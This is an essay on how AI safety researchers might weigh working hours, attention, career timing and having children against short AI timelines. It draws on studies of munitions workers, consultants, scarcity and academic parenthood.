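The reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness, which means that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help against it. Someone who spends ten years on AI safety may discover that they worked on the wrong part of the problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that later tools would have made it easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

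Against this, Ord gave several reasons to start early. Changing a field's direction does more good the sooner it happens, and so does learning a skill, since there is more time to use it. Recruiting can also compound, because some recruits go on to recruit others. Ord thought one early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He advised spending the following decade mostly on growth, training and direction, and leaving most of the research on particular risks for afterwards.

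One reader replied that a movement needs something to gather around, and that people who only talk about doing research will attract others who like talking about research. Ord allowed for some early research for a similar reason. His own career is decent evidence for the general point. He and MacAskill started Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate, and it has since gained more than 10,000 members.

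Short timelines weaken the argument from growth, since compounding needs time. If each group of recruits enlarges the field by 20% a year, one person recruited now becomes about six people in ten years but only 1.7 in three. Short timelines also strengthen Ord's argument from what he calls serial depth. Some work has to happen in sequence, just as builders cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, and adding people at the end does not help. Ord was least certain about this argument, and business examples suggested to him that such sequences rarely need more than a couple of years' head start. That matters little with a decade to go, but with three years left, a project that needs two years of successive steps has to begin within one, and a researcher who postpones it to next autumn may be too late to finish it.

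So the last row of the table, where the first year counts double, may describe some researchers better than the row where only the final year counts. Someone running a training programme, or trying an idea that others could build on, has good reason to work hardest now, though someone waiting to test the next generation of models may not.

### Skills that go stale and work that AI takes over

The example also assumes that researchers keep what they learn, which is doubtful in a field where the systems under study change every few months. Suppose half of what someone learns in an hour is useless a year later, and half of the rest is useless the year after. If only the final year counts, the value of an extra hour now falls from 0.33 to about 0.06. If all years count equally, it falls from 2 to 1.42, most of which comes from the work done in the hour itself. Knowledge of one model's quirks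 will go out of date quickly, but the ability to design a fair experiment probably won't. Early hours therefore prepare people for later ones only if they are spent gaining more durable knowledge.

AI systems that do research complicate this further. If a tool due next year will do a task in a tenth of the time, an hour spent on that task today saves only six minutes of work next year. Unless somebody needs the result sooner, the researcher could take that hour off and lose very little.

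Other hours of work become more valuable as AI improves. Todd told 80,000 Hours in May 2026 that when AI takes over part of a job, whatever it can't yet do becomes the bottleneck. Software engineers now hand much of their coding to AI agents and complain that they are busier than ever because they can't review the results fast enough. Todd expects the human part of AI research to become more valuable in the same way until AI can do nearly all of it.

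That makes a large difference to the example. If AI tools double the value of a researcher's hour each year, an extra hour is worth 3.33 in the first year and 8 in the third, which strongly favors saving energy. But if AI takes over the whole job at the end of the second year, an extra hour in the third is worth nothing, and someone who saved their energy for it has wasted most of their chance to contribute. Qureshi, who interviewed Todd, cites an estimate by Jack Clark of Anthropic that there is a 60% chance of AI research being automated by the end of 2028. People might still have useful work to do after that, such as deciding what the systems should aim for and checking what they produce. But the most valuable year could come right before the first year in which an extra hour is worth nothing, and nobody can tell in advance which year is which.

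### What 80,000 Hours advises now

Todd published a rewritten edition of *80,000 Hours* in May 2026, ten years after the first. In *I'm publishing a book*, he repeats a joke that it should now be called *8,000 Hours*, which is four years of full-time work. He added chapters on the risks from AI and on which skills AI will make more valuable, revised the advice on building skills, and wrote more for people well into their careers.

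Todd compares jobs using mostly familiar criteria: impact, career capital (skills, connections and credentials), personal fit, satisfaction, and what a job teaches someone about which other jobs might fit. But the weights have changed. Someone with 40 years to work could spend ten or twenty of them building career capital and benefit from it in their fifties. With less time, immediate impact matters more, and career capital and exploration matter less.

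On The Cognitive Revolution, however, Todd said that the relevant horizon is the time until the years when a person can do the most good, rather than the time until AGI. Those years could come before AGI or well after it. He suggested that everyone plan at least five to ten years ahead. He was thinking of a recent post by Cotra about whether to get married, in which she put the expected length of a marriage at ten years, after which the world may be too strange to plan for.

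Todd sketches two curves for choosing which years to aim at. A person's ability to help rises with experience, while the difference each person can make falls as more people join the field and the world pays more attention to AI. The best year to aim for is where the curves cross, which he thinks is somewhat later for most people than the shortest forecasts. He told 80,000 Hours that someone who has spent ten years working their way up in government might be able to help ten or a hundred times as much as a new graduate.

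Using the lower figure, and ignoring whatever the graduate contributes on the way up, a year of work in ten years' time is worth ten times a year of work now, multiplied by the chance that it comes before transformative AI. The probabilities Ord reads off Kokotajlo's forecast give about a 24% chance that transformative AI arrives after January 2037, so waiting is worth 2.4 times as much as acting now. On Ord's own forecast, the chance is a little over half, and waiting is worth more than five times as much. But the second of Todd's curves, the decline in the difference each person's work makes as the field grows, can cancel this advantage. If each person's work makes only a fifth as much difference by then, the graduate should act now on Kokotajlo's forecast, and the two options are close to equal on Ord's. Nobody has measured that decline, and the answer depends on it as much as on the date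 of AGI.

People who want to move into the field now can do so faster than in most career changes. Todd describes a route that takes about three months: read the main arguments, pick a broad kind of work, ask people in the field how someone with those skills could help, apply widely, and produce something to show employers. He admits that many of these jobs are very competitive. Those who get no offers can spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere, or stay in their current jobs and donate or help build political support. He also hopes that if the world gets through the arrival of AGI, "then we can chill".

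An established professional has less to gain from waiting. Todd says that people whose abilities are no longer rising quickly can concentrate on the short scenarios, and 80,000 Hours (2026) notes that older people can often contribute sooner than younger ones. The organisation aims its services mainly at people between 18 and 45, so those with the strongest reason to hurry are towards the upper end of that range. Many of them have small children, ageing parents and a mortgage.

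## How hours and attention turn into research

Putting a price on a researcher's hour means assuming that an hour saved on laundry or a mortgage application becomes an hour of useful research. Someone who already works 50 hours a week may be too tired to do much useful work in the 51st, or may spend it distracted by the mortgage.

### What shell factories showed about long weeks

Some of the best figures on long hours come from British munitions factories in the First World War. The government had suspended its limits on working hours, and men commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week. A committee responsible for the workers' health sent investigators to find out what the extra hours produced. Pencavel (2014) analysed the investigators' records with modern statistics in *The Productivity of Working Hours*.

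The main data set has 122 weekly observations, mostly from 1916, on four groups in one large factory: about 100 women shaping fuze parts, 40 women cutting screw threads, 56 men and 15 teenage boys. Most munitions workers earned piece rates, so the wage sheets recorded their output, and the workers did not know that researchers would look at it. A group's average week ranged from 24 to 72.5 hours. These hours exclude meals, setting up and interruptions, so the workers spent longer than this at the factory.

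Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and output peaked at about 63 hours. The table gives output as the number of hours at the full rate that would produce it. It treats the value of an extra hour as falling steadily from full at 49 hours to zero at 63.

| Hours worked in the week | Output, in hours at the full rate |
|---|---|
| 40 | 40.0 |
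| 49 | 49.0 |
| 56 | 54.3 |
| 60 | 55.7 |
| 63 | 56.0 |
| 70 | 54.3 |

Increasing hours by 50%, from 40 to 60, therefore raises output by 39%, and the last four hours add less than an hour and a half's worth of output.

For the same number of weekly hours, output was about 10% lower when people worked on Sunday instead of resting. Pencavel estimated that people produced slightly more in six eight-hour days than in seven ten-hour days, despite working 22 fewer hours.

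Pencavel acknowledges that the data are limited. Hours varied with military orders, holidays, illness and material shortages, not by random assignment. Workers who had made themselves sick through overwork were missing from the records, which would make long weeks look less harmful than they were. In a second set of records, on 43 women who cut the ends off heavy shell forgings, output rose linearly with hours, though most of the women worked fewer than 49 hours a week. *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (Pencavel, 2016) returns to the munitions records to compare neighbouring weeks, and argues that a long week leaves too little time to recover before the next one.

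Nobody seems to have done the same for researchers, and it is hard to see what they would count. A tired machinist makes fewer shells, but a tired researcher may misread an experiment and spend a month on the wrong explanation, so extra hours could stop being useful well before 49 a week. They could also remain useful beyond that point. Someone who has a whole problem in their head on Thursday evening may get more done in three more hours then than in three fresh hours on Monday, and two people working 60 hours spend less time explaining things to each other than three people working 40. The munitions figures are therefore a reason to be suspicious of a 60-hour week, but they don't show how many hours a particular researcher should work.

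### A night off that consultants had to take

Management consultants do work that is closer to research, and they are convinced that they can't stop working. *Making Time Off Predictable* (Perlow and Porter, 2009) reports a survey of 1,000 consultants, bankers, lawyers and similar professionals. Of the respondents, 94% worked at least 50 hours a week, and nearly half of that group worked more than 65. Most of them spent another 20 to 25 hours a week monitoring their BlackBerrys outside the office.

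Perlow and Porter persuaded the Boston Consulting Group to make some of its staff take time off. They began with a team of four that served a new client the firm badly wanted to keep. Each consultant had to take one full day off in the middle of every week, and the firm added a fifth person so that the client still got the equivalent of four. A second team kept its normal staffing, but each member had one night a week when they could not work or check messages after six. The consultants resisted at first. Some felt guilty whether or not they worked on their night off, and one thought the firm would promote people who appeared to work harder.

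Most of the consultants took the time off anyway. The first team took 90% of its days off in the week planned, and the second took 98% of its nights off. Ten more teams then tried the night off, and over five months their agreement with the statement "I feel respected for setting boundaries" rose from 3.7 to 5.2 on a seven-point scale. Consultants on the experimental teams also scored their work 0.3 to 0.7 points higher than other consultants did on all six measures, which included job satisfaction and the value they thought they were delivering to clients.

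The consultants rated themselves, though, and Perlow and Porter did not measure what the teams produced. Besides the night off, the teams held weekly meetings about how the work was going. One manager estimated that the team spent 30% of its time in these meetings on how it worked, instead of the usual 5%. Perlow and Porter coached the first two teams themselves, and the firm gave the next ten full-time facilitators. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the head of the Boston office strongly supported the idea and let the researchers study the staff for a year to find the right team to start with. Any of this could have improved the work even without the night off.

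Still, these teams retained their demanding clients even though each member was unreachable one night a week, which the consultants had thought impossible. An alignment team that thinks it is too busy for this could easily test it. The rule against checking messages may have mattered more than the hours off, because a consultant who watches her phone during dinner is neither working nor resting.

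### Lost hours and lost attention

Everyday concerns can take up a researcher's working hours or their attention. A dentist appointment during the workday takes up an hour. A researcher loses attention when they are distracted at work, or when they spend a walk composing a reply to their landlord when they might have been thinking about a proof. An extra hour of work time makes up for the dentist appointment, but it doesn't stop the researcher from thinking about their landlord.

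In *The Top Idea in Your Mind* (2010), Paul Graham, who co-founded the startup funder Y Combinator, makes the best-known case that the second kind of loss is worse. He thinks most people have one idea at a time that their thoughts drift towards when nothing directs them, for instance in the shower. Only that idea benefits from this "ambient thought", and Graham has come to believe that hard problems can't be solved without it. People can't directly control where their thoughts drift, but they can influence this by choosing what situations they get into.

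Graham had seen startups stop making progress whenever they looked for investors. When he raised money himself, he concluded that the cause was that money became what he thought about in the shower, not the time spent in meetings. The two funds he raised for Y Combinator were not difficult to raise, but both took months. Disputes have the same effect. After Isaac Newton published his theory of colours in 1672, critics in Liège pestered him until he swore to give up publishing. His biographer Westfall thought this an overreaction, since Newton had written them only five replies over a year, totalling fourteen pages. Graham sides with Newton, because the dispute kept Newton from thinking about other things.

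This is one man's introspection, and Graham admits that he is often wrong about what his own top idea is. The startups are weak evidence too, since a founder seeking investors is also travelling, pitching and possibly close to bankruptcy. Hamming held much the same view of the subconscious, but Graham's advice is narrower. He warns against money and disputes in particular, and doesn't mention children, dinners or hobbies. On his account, a researcher who leaves at four to play with her child, with the problem still on her mind, may lose less than an hour of progress for each hour she is away.

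### What unfinished tasks leave behind

Sophie Leroy, who studies attention at work, has tested a smaller version of this idea. Leroy's *Attention Residue* describes how part of people's attention stays on one task after they move to another. This happens most easily when they leave the first task unfinished, are interrupted, or expect to have to rush it later.

The evidence comes from two experiments in Leroy's *Why is it so hard to do my work?* (2009), which Jarrett describes in *The surprising benefits of time pressure at work* (2009). In the first, 84 undergraduates did a word task and then assessed job applicants' CVs. Some students got a version of the word task that they could finish, and others got an impossible one. Leroy put half of the students under time pressure by telling them that other people had struggled to finish in the five minutes allowed. Between the two tasks, the students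 had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were real words. Some of the words came from the first task, and anyone who recognised those unusually fast was probably still thinking about that task.

The students who had finished the first task under time pressure showed the fewest signs of still thinking about it. Finishing without time pressure did not help in the same way. In the second experiment, with 78 students, those who had finished under pressure also did better on the next task, reviewing CVs. They were the most confident that they had completed the first task, and Leroy thinks this sense of closure let them move on.

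These were small groups of students doing short exercises that meant nothing to them. *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* (2023) reports that in all three experiments people performed worse when they went back to a task after an interruption. Neither set of results can confirm what Graham says about the shower, because they concern the minutes after a switch, whereas he is writing about months and about thoughts that come when no task is under way.

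Leroy helps explain why a small matter can be so distracting. An unanswered letter from the tax office may need only twenty minutes of work, but it can interfere with everything else that day until someone deals with it. Work also intrudes on home life when a researcher stops at six with a bug half fixed and is still thinking about it at dinner. Graham might count that as useful ambient thought, but it may also distract the researcher from their family. Trouble switching off was the most common complaint in a 2026 survey of people working on AI risk and similar problems.

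### Money worries and mental capacity

A large research literature supports Graham's point about money, or is at least related to it. Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues (2013), in *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function*, asked 101 shoppers at a New Jersey mall to imagine problems such as a car that needed repairs. The repair cost $150 for half the shoppers and $1,500 for the other half. While they considered what to do, they took a test of abstract reasoning, in which they picked the missing piece of a pattern, and a test of self-control. Mani and colleagues then split the shoppers at the median income, adjusted for household size.

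Richer and poorer shoppers did about equally well when the repair was cheap. When it was expensive, the poorer half did much worse and the richer half's performance did not change. The effects in this experiment and its repeats were very large, close to a standard deviation, but they did not appear when the same numbers were used in problems unrelated to money. When Mani and colleagues paid for correct answers, the poorer shoppers still did worse and earned 18% less.

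To see whether real poverty did the same, Mani and colleagues tested 464 Indian sugarcane farmers, who get most of their income once a year. The farmers solved an average of 4.35 out of ten reasoning problems before the harvest, when nearly all of them had unpaid loans, and 5.45 afterwards. Mani and colleagues concluded that differences in food, work and stress could not explain the change.

Other parts of this research have held up badly. In *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity*, Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan (2026) separate two claims. They say there is some support for the first, that worrying about a shortage uses up mental capacity. The second, called tunnelling, is that a shortage makes people focus on whatever they are short of and neglect everything else. The evidence for tunnelling came mainly from one 2012 paper, especially from a game in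 which players shot blueberries at targets. "Poor" players had three shots per level and "rich" players had fifteen. The poor players aimed for longer and scored more points per shot, apparently because they were concentrating harder.

tho Pesch and colleagues compared only the first three shots on each level, which both groups could take, and the advantage disappeared. The rich players' average was lower because they kept shooting after most of the targets had gone. The poor players had also seemed reckless in borrowing extra shots at ruinous interest. But they ran out of shots, and so had to decide whether to borrow, on 45% of levels, compared with 2% for the rich players.

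Graham's claim loses some support here because tunnelling is the claim closest to it, although a game about blueberries is a poor test of what a founder thinks about in idle moments. Evidence from the broader field is mixed. *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research* reports replications of 20 scarcity studies, with some strong successes and some clear failures. In *Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making*, a 2026 experiment in rural China, thinking about urgent expenses lowered reasoning scores by 8.4 percentage points in Yunnan and had no effect in Shaanxi. Neither income nor the time since people were last paid explained who was affected. *Do scarcity-related cues affect the sustained attentional performance* (2025) notes that there is still no full theory of when scarcity affects thinking and in whom.

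Money trouble probably makes some people think less clearly for a while. The effect is probably smaller than in the mall study, which compared groups of only about 25 people. Shoppers in the richer half could think about a $1,500 bill without thinking less clearly, so these results apply more to a researcher whose grant runs out in March than to one with a salary from a large AI company.

### What a safety researcher's day contains

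How much a lost hour matters depends on what the researcher would have done with it. *What is it like doing AI safety work?* (2023), a post from the organisation Nonlinear, collects ten researchers' descriptions of their days. The researchers are not a random sample, and the interviews took place around 2022, before AI agents took over much of the coding.

When Alex Turner worked on experiments, he spent about six hours a day coding, one reading, and one or two in conversation. Justin Shovelain, who runs a small strategy organisation, spent a day a week on emails, grants and paperwork, a day reading, and one or two days advising and discussing. That left him one to one and a half days to think alone. At OpenAI, William Saunders had meetings three days a week, and staff tried to keep the other two free of them. Ethan Perez liked to write something during the day, run it overnight and look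 at the results in the morning.

Much of the working week goes on things other than hard thinking, and several of the researchers protected the hours that were left. Ondrej Bajgar kept his mornings free of meetings and spent them at a whiteboard, away from his computer. He was usually low on energy in the afternoons and often got little done, so he eventually gave in and started taking a nap and a run. Having to collect a child at three might therefore take away almost none of his productive time, while a plumber who could only come at nine would take up the best part of his day.

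The interviews also suggest that some changes in how researchers work can raise productivity much more than longer hours could. John Wentworth had begun working through his theoretical problems aloud with a colleague, David Lorell, who asked for examples and clarifications. Wentworth estimated that this made him two to five times as productive at theory. Even if he overestimated and the true figure was 1.5, the gain would match the most he could expect from increasing his hours from 40 to 60 a week. Wentworth also listed insightful "shower thoughts" among his favourite parts of the job, while Turner disliked being distracted by social media and other things.

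### When longer hours produce less

Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement site Clearer Thinking, gave 80,000 Hours an equation in 2026 that puts these pieces together:

value produced = time × efficiency × importance.

Time is the hours someone works, efficiency is how much they get done per hour, and importance is how much the work matters. Greenberg measures importance by the person's own values, which for an alignment researcher presumably include whether the work makes AI safer. He thinks productive people try to work more hours because time is the simplest of the three to change, but that it is often the worst one to change unless they were working too little.

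A researcher who works 50 hours a week, with efficiency and importance both set at 1, produces a value of 50. If they work 60 hours and tire like the munitions workers, their efficiency falls to about 0.93, but the value still rises to 55.7 if importance stays at 1.

Now suppose the researcher finds some of the extra time by dropping a weekly lunch with people from other teams and the hour they used to spend asking whether the project was still worth doing. They finish more experiments, but on slightly worse questions, and importance falls to 0.88. The value is now 60 × 0.93 × 0.88, or about 49. They are working ten more hours and producing a little less value than before, but they are unlikely to notice because they are finishing more experiments.

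The figure of 0.88 is invented, but a fall of that size seems easy to cause in a field where people disagree so much about what is worth doing. Bajgar stopped every half hour or so to check that he was still working towards his larger goal, because he knew he could get absorbed in something difficult and useless. Hamming's colleagues who kept their doors closed got more done but drifted towards the wrong problems. The equation can equally support longer hours, since a researcher who gives up an evening of television to work will produce more if their efficiency and judgement don't suffer.

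### Which concerns cost hours and which cost attention

By the same equation, a time diary can be a misleading guide to lost output. A parent who leaves early twice a week and never makes up the time might lose five hours out of 50, which is 10% of their output if nothing else changes. Someone in a dispute with a landlord might spend only one hour a week on it, but if it also makes them 20% less efficient in the other 49, they lose about 22% of their output. The 20% is an assumption, not a figure from any study, and for some people it would be close to zero.

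Cooking, cleaning, commuting, exercise, school runs, dentist's appointments and dinners with friends mainly take up hours. They end, and they usually leave nothing to decide afterwards. They displace little research if they fall when the researcher would have been answering emails. A planned holiday also mostly takes up hours.

Some problems take up a researcher's attention even when they need very little time, such as debts, lawsuits, quarrels with relatives or colleagues, a job that may end by spring, or a pending test result. The researcher can't stop thinking about them just by deciding to concentrate, so it can be worth spending a whole working day to settle one. For the same reason, paying a disputed $300 bill that one doesn't owe may be a good use of money, at least for someone who can afford it and won't keep resenting it.

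Some concerns take both hours and attention. A seriously ill parent needs visits and phone calls, and is on the researcher's mind between them. A school run takes both when the meeting before it always overruns, because the researcher spends the last half hour watching the clock. Following the news also takes hours, in pieces so small that nobody counts them. A feed has no last item, so reading more never gives the sense of having finished that helped the students in Leroy's study move on.

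## Children and partners

A small child takes up time and attention for years. People in AI safety who are thinking of having a child want to know how much it would set back their work. Many also ask whether it is fair to have a child whose life AI might cut short, and whether they could wait a few years until things are clearer. They often treat these as one question, but someone with a good nanny, a helpful husband and no concerns about her output can still lie awake worrying about what the world will be like when her daughter is ten.

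### What children cost in papers

Nobody seems to have measured how having children affects alignment researchers' work, but there is a good deal of evidence on academics. *The unequal impact of parenthood in academia* (Morgan, Way and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 3,064 professors of computer science, business and history in the United States and Canada, and matched 1,880 of them to their publications. To separate the effect of a child from the effect of getting older, it paired parents with childless colleagues of the same sex, field and year of birth, and gave each childless colleague an imaginary date for a first child's birth. It compared how many papers the two groups wrote per year before and after the real or imaginary birth.

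Men and women published at similar rates before they had children. Immediately after their first child was born, mothers' yearly output fell by 17% in computer science and 48% in history, with business in between. Fathers' output generally did not fall, except in history. The drop was smallest in the field where researchers have the most co-authors, although Morgan and colleagues could not tell whether co-authors were the reason. Much alignment research is co-authored in the way computer science is, so 17% is probably the best starting guess for the drop in a mother's output in the field.

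Most of the drop in publishing came in the first few years after the birth, and the results were inconclusive on whether any of it lasted. Over the ten years after the birth, mothers in computer science wrote 17.6 fewer papers than fathers, a gap that would take them about five years to make up. For people who became parents after 2000, the gap was only 5.4 papers, or about a year's work. It narrowed because mothers were publishing more. Fathers' output had not fallen, even though more of them were taking leave.

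Children explain only part of that gap. Morgan and colleagues attribute 87.6 to 95.6% of the difference between men and women to parenthood, but those percentages seem to be the output of childless women as a share of childless men's. Comparing the gaps gives a lower figure. Early in their careers, mothers in computer science wrote 13.1 fewer papers than fathers, and childless women wrote 5.2 fewer than childless men, so children would explain about 60% of the mothers' shortfall. *How parenthood contributes to gender gaps in academia* also reports that women published less than men whether or not they were parents.

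A more serious weakness of the survey is that it reached only people who were still professors, so it missed mothers who had given up and left. Cairo, Lassen and colleagues avoided this problem by using Danish register data, and their results are worse for mothers. Eight years after a first birth, according to Optics & Photonics News' *Parenthood and the Academic Career Ladder*, having a child had cut mothers' chances of working at a university by 29% and fathers' by 14%. Mothers' chances of tenure were down 35% after three or four years and still down 23% after eight. By then they also had 31% fewer publications than fathers, as The Persistent's *The Motherhood Penalty Hits Women’s Academic Careers Hard* reports. Denmark has generous leave and childcare, so a shortage of nurseries can't fully explain these results.

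These findings may not fully apply to alignment. Someone who leaves a Danish university for a company will probably publish less even if she does excellent work there, and an alignment researcher who makes the same move is still an alignment researcher. But Cairo and colleagues also found that childcare and the difficulty of moving explained the results, while differences in ambition did not, and that the losses were larger in very competitive environments. AI safety is competitive, and people who work in it are often asked to move to Berkeley or London.

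Other researchers find no clear effect. *Parenthood and care in academia* (Ruberto, Alesci and colleagues, 2026) pooled earlier results in five small meta-analyses. The pooled estimates could not be distinguished from zero, and results varied enormously between studies. In the paper's own survey, parenthood had no robust link with publications after adjusting for age, job and caring duties, among other things. A large link would have been surprising, since adjusting for caring duties removes the main way a child would reduce anyone's output.

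 The finding fits a simple picture in which care does the damage and parenthood as such does little.

*The relationship between parenting engagement and academic performance* reports that, in couples where both partners are academics, the parent who takes the lead in childcare is about 11% less productive than parents who share it. The figure is roughly the same for men and women, but mothers are still usually the lead parent. In the Danish survey, 55% of mothers said they would do all or most of the night care, compared with 11% of fathers, according to Physics Today's *Study of Danish academics reveals child penalty*.

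Outside help seems to matter too. *Scientist Mothers Working in Childcare Deserts Are Less Likely to Attain Tenure* (2026) reports that among scientists working where childcare was scarce, mothers were about nine percentage points less likely than fathers to get tenure. Elsewhere the gap was two points, which could be chance. Scientists without children showed no such pattern, which makes it harder to attribute the gap to other features of those places.

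A researcher can therefore avoid much of the loss by handing the care to someone else. But if that person is a partner who also works on alignment, the loss just shifts to the partner's work.

### What people in the field have decided

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has one child and has written that AI is the reason he does not have a second. His estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 had risen from 30% to above 70%. He thinks the decision depends largely on whether a person is working to reduce the risk and whether a child would seriously get in the way. In his own case, he thought it would.

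Michelle Hutchinson, who ran the one-on-one advice programme at 80,000 Hours, and her husband had planned on having children since they were 18. She gave little thought to how a child would affect her impact, and did not think wanting to help the world required her to give up the things that mattered most to her. Concern for her impact was a reason not to have a second child, but her husband wanted to stop at one anyway.

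When her son was three, Hutchinson guessed that she worked five and a half days a week instead of six, a cut of about 8%. She expected her career to do somewhat less good than it would have without him, but still a similar amount. She had mostly cut dinners with people in her field, time with colleagues and reading out of curiosity. She also travelled once or twice a year instead of every six weeks. These activities are easy to cut because they have no deadlines, but they are also how people find out that they are working on the wrong problem. The loss to her work may therefore be more than 8%, and it would be hard for her to see.

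Hutchinson's account also shows that the effect of parental leave depends on the employer. She was helping to set up a research institute in Oxford when she and its director were pregnant at the same time. The institute was a year old and had only a couple of other staff. They found good people to cover for them and it kept doing well, but Hutchinson says this could have been a major setback in other circumstances.

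An anonymous EA couple who both worked 50 to 60 hours a week made the most elaborate decision on record about whether to have a child. They spent roughly 400 hours on it over two years, time they valued at $40,000. They built spreadsheets, stayed with families they knew, and drew up a timetable of a typical day in half-hour blocks. The timetable helped them notice misunderstandings, such as what each of them meant by looking after the baby "sometimes". Each then named conditions for saying yes, and one of the man's was that the baby should not normally disturb his sleep.

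They had a son, hired a nanny for 50 hours a week at about £40,000 a year, and found that nearly all their predictions held. But the baby was only a few months old when they reported this. In Denmark, mothers' chances of tenure were lowest three or four years after the birth, so the spreadsheet's predictions had not yet been tested over the harder years.

One of their arguments applies regardless of how the baby slept. The mother thought her choices could change her lifetime impact by a factor of two or even ten, but that nothing was likely to change her happiness that much. A child might therefore add a lot to her happiness for a small loss of impact, and make her more willing to make a sacrifice later, such as moving abroad for a job, when it would matter more.

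She also worried that if everyone in the movement made the same calculation and decided against children, the movement would put off most adults, who want them. Julia Wise, a longtime member of the EA community, similarly writes in *Raising children on the eve of AI* that it would be corrosive if going without children became a way to show dedication. She accepts both "I'm allowed to make this decision as I like" and "I care more about the work" as reasonable positions, but she is skeptical that parenthood makes people more productive, especially mothers. The professors who became parents did publish slightly more than their childless colleagues in computer science and business, but they had done so before having children.

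### Whether a short life would be a good one

Some people would have children without hesitation if only their own work were at stake, but hold back because they fear the child will die young. Wise answers that a reasonably happy life is worth living even if it is cut short. She thinks most children are having a pretty good time from about the age of one, so another five, ten or twenty years would be well worth having. When she and her husband asked their older children, the children said they were glad to be alive even if humans did not last much longer.

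Her friend's parents faced the same choice in the 1980s and asked their priest whether it was right to have a child who might die in a nuclear war. The priest said yes. Others in the field point out that for most of history, parents had children knowing that many would die before they grew up. This shows that people can love and raise children under such a threat, but it is weaker evidence that those parents were right to have children, since they had little contraception and often needed the labour.

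A person can also accept that a short life is good without concluding that anyone has a reason to start one. If a couple decide against having a child, nobody misses out. Wise's argument works best as a reply to people who want a child but think having one would be wrong. It gives people who don't want a child no reason to have one. She admits that she has assumed death is the worst that could happen. The possibility that people survive but suffer terribly would be a much stronger objection, and she says she has not properly thought it through.

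One parent-to-be asked whether a child's happiness would be false if the child had no future. The parent of a toddler replied that their own childhood had been happy because of books and games, and that as a child they had not thought about the future at all. One person who answered worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the most pessimistic organisations in AI safety, and was having a child that year.

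Forecasts also affect how parents bring up their children. In a conversation recorded in September 2025, Rodriguez and Wiblin of 80,000 Hours discussed a child who would finish university in 2044. Wiblin thought his son was very unlikely ever to have an ordinary office job, and planned to care more about whether he was flourishing than whether he could get through dull work. Wise's children still go to school, because they were unhappy without it during the pandemic, but the family travels more, even when it means missing lessons.

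### A child now, in four years or never

The professors in the North American survey became parents at 33 on average. Suppose a researcher of that age wants one child and could have it now or at 37. Suppose also that she loses 17% of her output for five years after the birth and nothing after that. Her total loss is 0.85 of a year's work, close to the one-year gap between mothers and fathers in computer science since 2000.

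Her work matters for three more years on the short timeline and twenty on the long one. The table also includes a much harsher assumption, that she permanently loses 31% of her output. This figure is the Danish gap in publications between mothers and fathers after eight years, and treating all of it as permanent and caused by the child is deliberately pessimistic.

| When she has the child | Short timeline, loss fades | Short timeline, loss lasts | Long timeline, loss fades | Long timeline, loss lasts |
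|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 17% | 31% | 4% | 31% |
| In four years | 0% | 0% | 4% | 25% |
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of the output that matters. For a father like the average one in computer science, every entry would be zero.

If the timeline is long and the loss fades, a woman saves no work time by waiting to have a child, because she loses the same 0.85 of a year later. On Mark Xu's model, the lost time comes off the end of her career in either case. If the timeline is short, waiting saves half a year of work out of three, the same length as the absence that lowered a researcher's expected best paper by about 9%. Never having the child saves no more than waiting does, so a short timeline is a reason to postpone having a child but not to rule it out.

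She doesn't know which timeline she is on. If she gives the short one a 50% chance, close to Kokotajlo's forecast, waiting saves her about three months of work in expectation. Toby Ord gives about a 10% chance that transformative AI comes within three years, and on his forecast waiting saves less than three weeks. Counting the timelines in between would raise both figures somewhat.

She has to weigh this against the chance that, if she waits, she will never have a child. Conceiving takes longer on average at 37 than at 33, and miscarriages are more common. If waiting adds even a 10% risk that she ends up without a child she badly wanted, she is accepting that risk in exchange for three weeks to three months of work. Some people would make that trade, though many would not. It would be more attractive to a woman of 27, who can wait four years at little risk, and to a man whose partner is 27.

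So the result depends mainly on how likely she thinks the short timeline is and how much of the care she will do herself. On the long timeline, it also matters a great deal whether the loss of output lasts, and the evidence on that is poor. If her partner takes the lead at home, or they can afford plenty of childcare, the forecast hardly matters because she would lose little output.

The example leaves out pregnancy. Rodriguez, who was six months pregnant when she and Wiblin recorded their conversation, had spent the first three months too sick to work as much as usual. Someone who expects the next year to be decisive could lose much of it before the baby arrives. The example also treats the five years after the birth as equally hard, although a newborn usually disrupts sleep far more than a four-year-old, so a researcher who expects the decisive year to be 2030 might do better to have the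 baby now.

Some reasons to wait have nothing to do with AI. Physics Today reports that in Denmark, the loss of tenure was smaller for women who had an academic job before their first child. Hutchinson advises getting some valuable experience first, because employers are more flexible with people they would struggle to replace. When 80,000 Hours was based in San Francisco and encouraged its staff to move there, it let her stay in Britain with her family.

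### Partners and old friends

Some people also give up dating. Rob Price of Business Insider has reported on a researcher who did so for the work. This saves only a few evenings a week, and people tend not to do their best thinking on tired evenings. It may also leave them without children before they have considered whether they want any. Relationships have already become less common among young adults. Rodriguez and Wiblin cite figures for the EU, where 67% of people aged 25 to 35 were in relationships in 1990 and 53.5% are now.

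For those who do have partners, the partners often make sacrifices for the work too. Hutchinson's husband has a flexible job and usually settles their son at night. Someone who takes a job in Berkeley may be asking a partner to leave a career, a city and friends for a cause the partner finds only moderately convincing. If the partner is unhappy there, the researcher may leave within a year, and both will have given up a good deal for very little alignment research.

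Children put a further strain on couples. The couple with the spreadsheet read the research and concluded that relationships get worse on average after a birth, but they had been happy together for more than ten years and expected to be an exception. They thought their relationship had changed a little but was no worse. They still lived in a shared house with friends, so they could see people without arranging it.

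Old friendships can fade with less warning. After a year in the Bay Area among colleagues and housemates who all work on AI safety, a person may talk about the end of the world over breakfast without noticing that it sounds odd. One man in the field was bothered to find that he had picked up so much of the gestures and speech of those around him that somebody could tell who he had been spending time with.

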